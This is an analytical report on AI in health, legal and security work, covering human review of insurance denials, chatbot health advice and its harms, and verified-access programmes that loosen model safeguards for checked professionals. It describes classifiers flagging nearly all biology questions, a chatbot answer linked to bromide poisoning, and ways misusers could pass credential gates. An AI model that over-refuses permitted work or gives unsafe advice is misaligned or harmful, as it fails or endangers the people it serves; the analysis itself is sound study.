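Anthropic's policy requires an insurer that uses Claude to have a qualified person review any decision to refuse a claim. Where the law allows, the insurer can pay a claim without that review. The same exception covers approving care that a clinician has ordered and granting public benefits. This uses reviewers' time well by directing it to decisions that could hurt the person affected, but whether the review protects that person depends on who pays the reviewer and for what.

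The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer Cigna reviewed some claims with a program called PxDx, which compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged those that didn't match Cigna's list. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, averaging 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One minute per case would have taken 5,000 hours, roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one doctor.

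Cigna said that the program was simple sorting software and not AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that the reviews took place after patients had been treated. The denials therefore left people with bills but didn't directly stop their care. But nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have judged each patient's case individually. Cigna estimated in an internal document reported by ProPublica that only about 5% of patients would appeal, so few of the doctors' mistakes would be challenged.

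Done Global, a telehealth company, charged a subscription for treatment of attention deficit disorder, often with the stimulant Adderall. Every prescription had a licensed clinician's name on it, but the company made money when its clinicians agreed to prescribe. Federal prosecutors alleged that it paid prescribers according to how many patients received prescriptions, and paid nothing for follow-up care after the first consultation. Patients could have refill requests sent automatically every month. In November 2025 a jury convicted the company's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs illegally.

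The people who signed off at Cigna and Done could lose their licences, but the distant risk of discipline was weaker than daily pressure from the company that paid them. A law requiring a licensed person to decide may not change this. California has had such a requirement for medical-necessity denials since January 2025, but doctors were already signing Cigna's denials before then. Regulators could require records of how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software, and could forbid pay that depends on what reviewers decide. Time records can't prove that a review was careful, but they can show when reviewers spend too little time to read the files, as with an average of 1.2 seconds per case.

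## People who would otherwise get no advice

Rules that send AI advice through a doctor or lawyer can only protect people who can get one. Everyone else loses the advice. Whether that leaves them safer depends on what they would do without the AI and how well it would advise them.

### Asking before a visit, or instead of one

Most Americans who ask a chatbot about their health also see doctors. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. It found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, while 80% had asked a health professional. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report similar results from the West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Both surveys asked users for their reasons:

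| Reason for using AI | KFF: users in the past year | West Health-Gallup: users in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| To look things up before a visit, or before deciding on one | 41% | 59% |
| Couldn't afford to see a provider | 19% | 14% |
| Had no provider or couldn't get to one | 18% | 16% |

KFF's column includes only "major" reasons, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who had asked about their mental health later saw a professional. Young adults followed up least. Among all adults under 30, 36% had asked about their physical health and 21% had asked without following up, so more than half of those who asked saw nobody afterwards. Many may not have needed to, since KFF also counted general questions about health conditions.

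The Gallup survey asked more directly about people who use AI instead of a doctor. In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 14% of recent users said AI advice had stopped them from seeing a provider they otherwise would have seen. This doesn't show whether they needed the visit. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and asks chatbots whether a minor ailment is worth time off for an appointment. She saves an afternoon if the chatbot is right, but the runner with the sore calf may stay at home with a clot if she does the same.

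Gallup estimates that the 14% represents 14 million adults, which looks too high. If a quarter of American adults use AI for health, 14% of them is about nine million. The question was answered by 2,407 people, about 44% of the survey's sample, so Gallup may have used a broader definition of users for its estimate.

KFF's percentages imply that cost or lack of access to care was a major reason why 6% to 12% of all adults turned to AI, depending on how many people gave both reasons. These users are mostly young or poor. Lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30, but for only 6% of those aged 50 and over. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

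### What the companies' own figures add

AI companies can count far more conversations than a survey can cover, but they know less about why people ask. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If clinics close at weekends, those hours cover only 45 of the 168 hours in a week, so 73% of conversations would fall outside them if people asked at a constant rate. People ask less while they are asleep, so the figure does suggest some preference for evenings and weekends. It doesn't establish unmet need, because those people might have been able to wait until a clinic opened.

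OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Its state-by-state figures for a sample month add up to only about 555,000, close to the weekly figure, so one of the two is probably mislabelled. Someone who lives far from a hospital may still have a family doctor nearby.

Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot and found that nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. In many of the others, users asked for general information, which a rule about personal advice might not affect.

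Figures on legal questions are scarcer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of them. Legal questions were not among the four largest categories, so they made up no more than 11%. Some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic doesn't say how many, and it acknowledges that transcripts can't show whom people would have asked instead.

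### Waiting for a doctor, or going without a lawyer

A patient who can get a doctor may still wait weeks. In 2025 the staffing company AMN Healthcare surveyed doctors' offices in 15 large American metropolitan areas and found an average wait of 31 days for a new patient's appointment. The runner would do better to go to an urgent care clinic, but she would first have to realise that her leg needed urgent treatment. OpenAI's report says that about ten rural hospitals a year have closed or stopped admitting inpatients since 2010. It cites an estimate by the advisory firm Chartis that more than 400 others are vulnerable to closure.

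Lawyers are even harder to get. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model what happens when AI makes it easier to sue without a lawyer. A person with a claim worth *v* can hire a lawyer, represent themselves or drop the claim. They do best to represent themselves when

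*d*/*s* ≤ *v* ≤ (*c* − *d*)/(*l* − *s*)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that drafting their own documents costs people $1,000 in time and effort (*d*), a lawyer charges $5,000 (*c*), and the chance of winning is 20% alone (*s*) and 60% with a lawyer (*l*). People then represent themselves if their claim is worth between $5,000 and $10,000. If AI halves the drafting cost, the range widens to between $2,500 and $11,250. People with claims between $2,500 and $5,000 would otherwise have dropped them, while people with claims between $10,000 and $11,250 would have hired a lawyer and now accept a lower chance of winning. This assumes that people know their chances, which they would be less likely to do if a chatbot made a weak claim look strong.

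Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that produces legal AI benchmarks, also compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 federal districts. They presumably chose these petitions because few prisoners can use chatbots. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in ordinary cases than in the petitions, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. Household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, which fits Shah and Levy's evidence that most of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have hired a lawyer.

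The new plaintiffs are not mainly the poorest people, however. Cohen-Sasson found that the average number of self-represented filings per quarter rose from 4,152 before ChatGPT to 6,423 afterwards, while the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. These figures imply that filings with a waiver rose by about 30% and filings without one by about 70%.

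### Poisoned by a salt substitute

The best-known report of physical harm from chatbot advice appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks there with bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations.

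His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell what he had asked or whether ChatGPT's answer was about cleaning, where bromide can replace chloride. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. That makes his account plausible but doesn't establish what the chatbot told him. Liu's *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* cites other case reports in which chatbots encouraged people to stop psychiatric medicines abruptly or to discount professional advice.

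OpenAI's report includes cases that ended better. In one, a woman in San Francisco told ChatGPT that her mother had suddenly lost vision, which relatives in Indonesia had blamed on fatigue. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. The case is as plausible as the bromide one, but OpenAI chose which cases to include, and the daughter might have reached the same conclusion from a web search.

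Neither kind of story shows how often the advice helps or harms people. Calculating a rate of harm requires a full count of the people harmed and the number who received similar advice, and case reports provide neither. If ChatGPT seriously harmed one in a million of the 300 million people who, by OpenAI's count, ask it about their health each week, there would be 300 victims a week, and few would appear in a journal. If it saved one in a million, the company would have 300 rescues a week to choose from. Both collections of stories could therefore grow quickly whether the chatbot did far more good than harm or the reverse. The stories are still useful for finding faults to fix, such as failing to ask why someone wants to replace chloride.

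### Larger studies of harm and benefit

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, avoided the problem of selected stories by paying 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their whole chat histories. These included 15,555 conversations about health. Another AI model, Google's Gemini, scored the safety of each reply from one to seven. It rated 21% to 26% of the conversations in each country as high-risk, meaning that at least one reply scored three or lower. Among questions about the user's own condition and its care, the share was 40% to 48%.

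The researchers then rescored 5,657 conversations using a profile of what the user had told ChatGPT before, such as having an ulcer or an operation. About a quarter of those that had looked safe were now rated high-risk, and ratings of fitness advice changed most. Conversations with newer models generally scored worse, although the newest, GPT-5.2, improved in two countries.

These scores measure risk, and nobody knows how many users followed the advice or came to harm. One author read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but no clinician checked Gemini's scores. In 44% of the 128, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. Playing down an emergency is dangerous for any user, but a missing referral matters less to someone who has no professional to go to, and the study didn't record which users had one.

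In the Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. This figure excludes advice that users didn't recognise as unsafe, which is more dangerous.

The best evidence of benefit comes from people who already had a doctor, not from people who would otherwise get no advice. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system that helps patients prepare questions for an appointment. Among the 802 participants, those who used the system got more from it than the others got from a minimally prompted chatbot built on the same model. Both groups used AI and the study didn't measure clinical outcomes, so it can't show whether AI made anyone healthier than they would have been without it.

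In the Chinese hospital trial by Chen and colleagues, patients with access to a chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. Chance could nearly explain that difference, and some patients may have sought care elsewhere. Access didn't reduce attendance at appointments, which is mildly reassuring if the worry is that chatbots lead people to skip visits, but all of these patients had already booked one.

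*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared users and non-users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, among people with chronic illnesses. Active users were less likely to have made two or more urgent care visits (9.5%, against 23.3% of non-users), but emergency department visits were about equally common in both groups. Because people chose whether to use Ash, the users may have been healthier or better organised to begin with.

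### Two arguments about fairness

Critics of releasing AI only through professionals can point out that this does little harm to people with a doctor, who can ask their question at the next appointment, while people without one lose the only personal advice they could get. The surveys support part of this argument, since the people who turn to AI because of cost or access are disproportionately young and poor.

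The opposing argument is that poor advice to these people widens the gap it is supposed to close. Liu warns of a "digital inverse care law", in which the people with the greatest needs get the weakest tools. This has some basis, since in July OpenAI offered its strongest health model only to paying users. A patient with a doctor also has someone to correct a bad answer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that failures therefore do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives, although they didn't measure this. Unequal use is a weaker objection, because a later KFF poll (2026) found that about three in ten adults at every income level use AI for health information at least monthly.

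AI can make poorer people better off even if it widens the gap between them and richer people. Suppose it cuts the rate of harm from 10% to 6% among people without a doctor, and from 3% to 1% among people with one. The first group's rate was about three times the second's and is now six times, even though it fell by four percentage points and the second's fell by only two. The wider gap would be a good reason to give the first group a better tool rather than take this one away.

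Withholding an AI tool makes sense only if people would do worse with it than with what they would otherwise use, which is often a web search. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people with 2024 chatbots did no better than people using their usual sources, which gives little support to either withholding or releasing the tool. High scores on legal tests don't settle the matter either. Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that experts have already tidied up the questions in those tests, while people without lawyers leave out facts and misunderstand the law.

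### The trial that would decide it

In the Gallup survey, between 16% and 30% of recent users cited cost or lack of access, depending on how many cited both, and 14% had skipped a visit because of AI advice. The two groups are too close in size for a count to settle the argument. It depends on how much the advice helps or harms each person without a doctor, and how much harm follows when someone skips a visit.

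A randomised trial could measure the first effect by recruiting people who had tried and failed to see a doctor. Researchers would offer half of them a chatbot, let the other half do as they normally would, and compare the two groups' health several months later. If 10% of people without the chatbot came to serious harm and the chatbot cut this to 8%, the trial would need about 3,200 people in each group, assuming everyone offered the chatbot used it. If only 17% did, as in the Chinese trial, it would need about 120,000 in each group. Researchers should therefore recruit people who already want to ask a question. They would also have to record which tools everyone used, because they couldn't stop the comparison group from opening ChatGPT.

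Researchers could measure the second effect by running the same trial with people who can get an appointment but haven't booked one, and counting both missed emergencies and skipped visits.

A trial of legal advice might be cheaper. Legal aid offices already turn people away, and could offer a random half of them a tested chatbot. In eviction cases, court records would show which tenants responded to the landlord's claim in time and which kept their homes.

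## Reserving capabilities for verified professionals

AI companies reserve some capabilities, or looser safeguards around them, for users whose identity and profession or purpose they have checked. This is called verified access, and the most developed programmes cover cybersecurity and biology. Some medical products also admit only clinicians, but for a different reason, and a restriction that protects people in one field may do little in the other.

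### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and people who work in those fields have to apply for it.

Much of the difference comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for restricted material. When a classifier finds some, a less capable model takes over. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes which requests were restricted in the previous version. Fable could search software for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), but requests for exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws) went to one of Anthropic's weaker Opus models, as did requests about life-sciences research.

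A classifier can't detect from a request what the user intends to do with the answer. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that the skills that help a security team find and fix a flaw also help a criminal exploit it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives similar examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

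Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. When it launched Fable 5 in June, the margin was so wide that the classifiers flagged almost all biology questions, including ones about symptoms and test results. A safeguard against biological weapons might have sent the runner's question about a sore calf to a weaker model. An update in August cut these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, so drug researchers still couldn't use Fable for much of their professional work.

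The Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers access to Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research. Anthropic and the US government chose the first participants together.

### From application to removal

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme shows how verified access works in practice. Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to do penetration testing, which means trying to break into the hospital's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what the firm has to do:

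1. Application. An administrator applies once for the whole firm and describes its security work.
2. Identity check. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant shows an official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
3. Proof of profession. An accreditation in security testing is enough. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has done recent work.
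4. Security attestation. The firm declares that it does background checks on staff, controls their devices and uses logins that resist phishing. These measures make it harder for a thief to get in with a tester's account.
5. Data retention. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do, so that it can look for misuse.
6. Adjusted safeguards. The firm's administrator turns on access for the testing team. Only the cybersecurity safeguards change, so the testers get no extra help with virology. Extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data remain banned.
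7. Removal. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The firm then needs a second approval, because it is working for a client, the hospital. The hospital may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and it can't prompt the model or see its raw output. The testers are therefore both verified users and reviewers. The rule is probably meant mainly to stop the capability from spreading, but it also gives the hospital a human check on the model's findings.

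The programme has three tiers, and the firm in this example would need the middle one:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
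| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The checks get stricter as the work gets more dangerous. Applicants for Defense Access mostly have to prove who they are and describe their work. Applicants for Specialized Access have to show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what the tier below doesn't let them do. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

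In the upper two tiers, Anthropic checks the organisation and largely relies on it to vouch for its staff. Anthropic's software can enforce some security rules, such as the expiry of access keys, but it can't verify that a background check was thorough. One careless firm could give up to 75 people a capability that Anthropic would refuse most of them if they applied individually.

### OpenAI's programmes

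OpenAI built a similar system for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described it as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels of access to GPT-5.5, a model it has since replaced. Everyone could use the ordinary version, which OpenAI's help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, recommended for reviewing and patching code. Verified defenders got more precise safeguards for jobs such as analysing malware. A separate variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, allowed authorised penetration testing after stronger checks. OpenAI had trained that variant mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test. At both companies, then, verification mostly affects which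 requests a model refuses, because the public version already has the underlying skill.

OpenAI's biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is much narrower. It is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use, then allows more detailed answers on dual-use topics (those with both helpful and harmful applications). It still blocks anything associated with weapons. The stricter selection makes sense because a pathogen can spread beyond anyone's control, whereas the victim of a cyberattack can often restore its systems. But a small laboratory with no OpenAI contract has no obvious way to get access.

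### What a clinician-only product protects against

OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Clinicians also check who their users are, although little of what they offer would help anyone hurt other people. Apple's study app gives members of the public answers drawn from OpenEvidence's research, so the content can't be the reason the check is needed.

An answer written for a doctor could mislead people without medical training about their own case, because it may leave out things every doctor knows, such as to ask about pregnancy before ordering a scan that uses radiation. Restricting access to verified professionals makes it more likely that the reader can fill in the gaps. It may also protect the company, because the American exemption for decision support covers only software for professionals.

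Restricting a model to verified professionals prevents misuse if it keeps an extortionist from getting an exploit. Refusing access isn't enough to protect people from the model's mistakes, because the runner who is turned away still has a sore calf and a question. She is safer only if she then sees a doctor who notices when the model is wrong, and physicians caught about a third of the errors in the experiments by Chanda and Biro. If she asks a weaker chatbot instead, the restriction has made her worse off.

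A licence therefore helps guard against mistakes because it is a rough sign of what its holder knows. Knowledge only makes a malicious user more dangerous, so a licence deters misuse mainly because its holder's identity is known and they have something to lose.

Some medical restrictions have to address both hazards. A prescription for a stimulant such as Adderall is supposed to show that the patient needs the drug and to limit resale. A few questions to an AI model pose a similar problem, because a toxicologist and a poisoner may want the same fact. A company could reasonably restrict such answers to verified users, but that wouldn't justify restricting ordinary advice about a swollen leg.

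### A gate's own error rates

Like a reviewer, a verification check can err in two ways, by admitting someone who means harm or by refusing someone who doesn't. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and ten of them intend harm (these numbers are made up). The check stops eight of the ten and wrongly refuses 5% of the others, or about 500 people. If each wrongly refused applicant loses work worth $2,000, the refusals cost about $1 million, or $125,000 for each malicious applicant stopped. Leaving aside the cost of running the checks, verification is worthwhile if each of those eight would have done more damage than that.

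An attack that shuts down a hospital could easily cost more than $125,000, unlike defacing a small company's website. A weapon that started an epidemic would do so much damage that the gate could be worthwhile even if it stopped only one malicious applicant in a century. The case for gating is therefore strongest where the worst outcome is catastrophic, and much weaker for routine security work that many people need.

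The real error rates are hard to measure, because a malicious applicant who gets in has good reason to behave normally at first, and a refused applicant rarely gives the company proof of good intentions. An AI company could hire people to submit realistic false applications and count how many succeed, much as a hospital could plant known errors among a reviewer's cases. That would test whether the checks detect false identities and credentials, but not whether they detect genuine professionals with bad intentions.

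### Credentials, intentions and records

Genuine professionals may be the harder problem. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the company blocked multiple accounts. Such research does not prove that anyone meant to build a weapon. But a life-sciences programme exists to admit scientists, so a check of their qualifications might have let all of them through.

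Credential checks are weakest against states seeking weapons, because a state could apply through a real institute with real scientists and a plausible project. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such states may also be the applicants most able to turn the model's help into a weapon.

Supporters of gating can reply that the check is only the first step. Once a company knows who its users are, it can compare what they do with what they said they would do. A verified virologist who starts asking for something unrelated to the stated project stands out more than an anonymous user would. The company can also close the account and make it hard for the same person to open another. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept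 closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

Traceability only works if the company keeps records and reviews them. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention for their internal use, which protects their confidential work but makes misuse harder to investigate. It is developing a system that would keep such records in the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer would by default do any human review. That may work well against an outsider who has stolen an account, but less well if the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse.

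Companies can also fail to monitor the people they trust. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic later downgraded the verdict in its February risk report. The contractors worked for the company, so they were easier to trace than the public, but the gap shows that an exemption for trusted people needs its own monitoring.

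### Time for defenders

Temporarily restricting access to a model can give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking skills than its predecessors, and offered it only to organisations that secure important software, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found 5,500 more by October in its own scans of open-source software. Of the total, more than 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high severity.

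Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. Even these figures show that the defenders used their time. But a vulnerability remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. If defenders spend their head start compiling a list of unfixed flaws, they could even add to the risk if the list leaks.

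The delay also gave Anthropic time to work on its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. The company launched Fable 5 in June with broad classifiers and later narrowed them. Fable 5.1 could search for vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had restricted.

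This resembles staged withdrawal in Utah, except that Anthropic is removing a restriction on users instead of a physician's review. It is a good way to manage access, because a restriction that made sense in April may do more harm than good by October. But Anthropic should have to justify the restrictions it keeps, since paying customers give it a commercial reason to loosen them and a reputation for caution gives it a reason not to.

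### Small and foreign applicants

Large organisations can meet verification requirements more easily because they already have certificates, a legal department and someone to fill in the forms. A freelance penetration tester, however skilled, can't get Red Team Access, because individuals can apply only for Defense Access. A company that wants access for its own testing team may have to show that it has a recognised security certificate or has spent at least a year running a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Small hospitals and water companies are unlikely to have either, and they may have the weakest defences.

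Foreign applicants face further obstacles. When version 5.1 launched, only some American organisations had access to Mythos, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. The earlier Glasswing programme was more international. According to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*, it added 150 organisations from more than fifteen countries, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly had access.

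The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave some reasons for refusing an organisation, including its legal environment, the risk that someone will pass the capability on, and the risk that a government will force the organisation to give it access. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible because a firm's good intentions are no protection if its government can seize its account. But they lead Anthropic to judge an applicant partly by where it is based, and a hospital can't do much about its country's laws.

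Both companies have tried to limit the exclusion. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and lets refused applicants reapply after a week. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* lists objective criteria and access for legitimate users of all sizes among OpenAI's principles. In 2025, Anthropic manually vetted users who were exempt from its classifiers, looking at each organisation's legitimacy and security. But it would be hard to give thousands of applicants the same attention within two days.

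Many small organisations are better served by getting the results without the capability. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. A volunteer who maintains widely used software gets a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether to trust the volunteer with a tool for attacking other people's software. This works less well in biology, where a researcher often needs to explore a question over many exchanges with the model.

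### Companies as licensing bodies

When an AI company decides which professionals can use the best tools, it takes on some of the work of a licensing board. Medical boards generally work under public law, must give reasons before taking away a licence, and can be challenged in court. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access in its "sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies. Its page listed grounds for refusal in October but no longer did by December.

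Professionals who lose access can still use the public models, so the loss may not end a career as losing a medical licence can. It could become more serious as security work comes to depend on AI. A penetration tester whose AI tool refuses to look for flaws won't keep many clients if competitors can find them in an hour. Members also depend on the company's other decisions, such as Anthropic's temporary suspension of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch.

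The best defence of the companies is that nobody else is vetting users. Gounder argues that there are no legal guardrails against this kind of misuse, so a company that refused to judge its users would have to block everyone or admit everyone. A company also knows more than a regulator about what its model can do. And since several companies run such programmes, an applicant wrongly refused by one can try another, which is impossible with a single state board. But an applicant rightly refused can also try another. Companies could prevent this by sharing what they know about applicants, but then one company's mistake could shut a person out everywhere.

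Companies could fix some of these problems without waiting for a law. They could publish their criteria, tell refused applicants why when it is safe to do so, and let someone outside the sales and security teams hear appeals. They could also report how many applicants they refuse, by the applicant's country and size. Public authorities would be better placed to decide questions such as which foreign hospitals can be trusted. However, if the US government is involved, a foreign power company may not want American officials to review its security.

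### Substitutes, and removing material from training

A developer that reserves a capability for verified professionals can't stop other people from using another developer's model. Open-weight models are the main concern, because anyone can download them and run them without a company monitoring their use. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed models.

If a refused attacker can do 80% of the intended damage with an open-weight model, the gate prevents only a fifth of it. In the earlier example, the full damage from each attack would then have to exceed $625,000 for the gate to be worthwhile. If refused professionals can also do 80% of their work with the substitute, the cost of refusing them falls by the same proportion, and the threshold returns to $125,000. Substitutes therefore weaken the case for gating mainly when attackers use them more readily than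 professionals do. Attackers probably will, because a hospital may forbid its staff to run an unfamiliar model on its systems, and attackers have no such rules.

The Chinese company Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This probably can't remove all of a model's hacking ability, because much of hacking is ordinary programming applied to a harmful purpose.

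Unlike a gate, removing material still has some effect after people download the model, when no company can check their identity or run a classifier. It also treats a freelance tester in Nairobi the same as a large American firm. But it weakens the model for defenders too, and Moonshot can't restore the missing skill for a hospital that proves a need for it. Someone with enough data and computing power might also be able to train some of that skill back in.

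The method may suit biology better, if the most dangerous biological knowledge is specialised and rare enough to remove without damaging much else. A company could train its public model without that material and keep a second, complete model for verified researchers. This would be safer than relying on classifiers alone, because a user who got past the public model's safeguards would have access to less of the dangerous material. But the company would have to train and test two models, whereas Anthropic needs only one for Fable and Mythos.

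Neither method controls what other developers release. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) called for investment that would make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". A hospital, for example, could install security fixes quickly and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. These measures would help whichever AI model an attacker used, and even if they used none.
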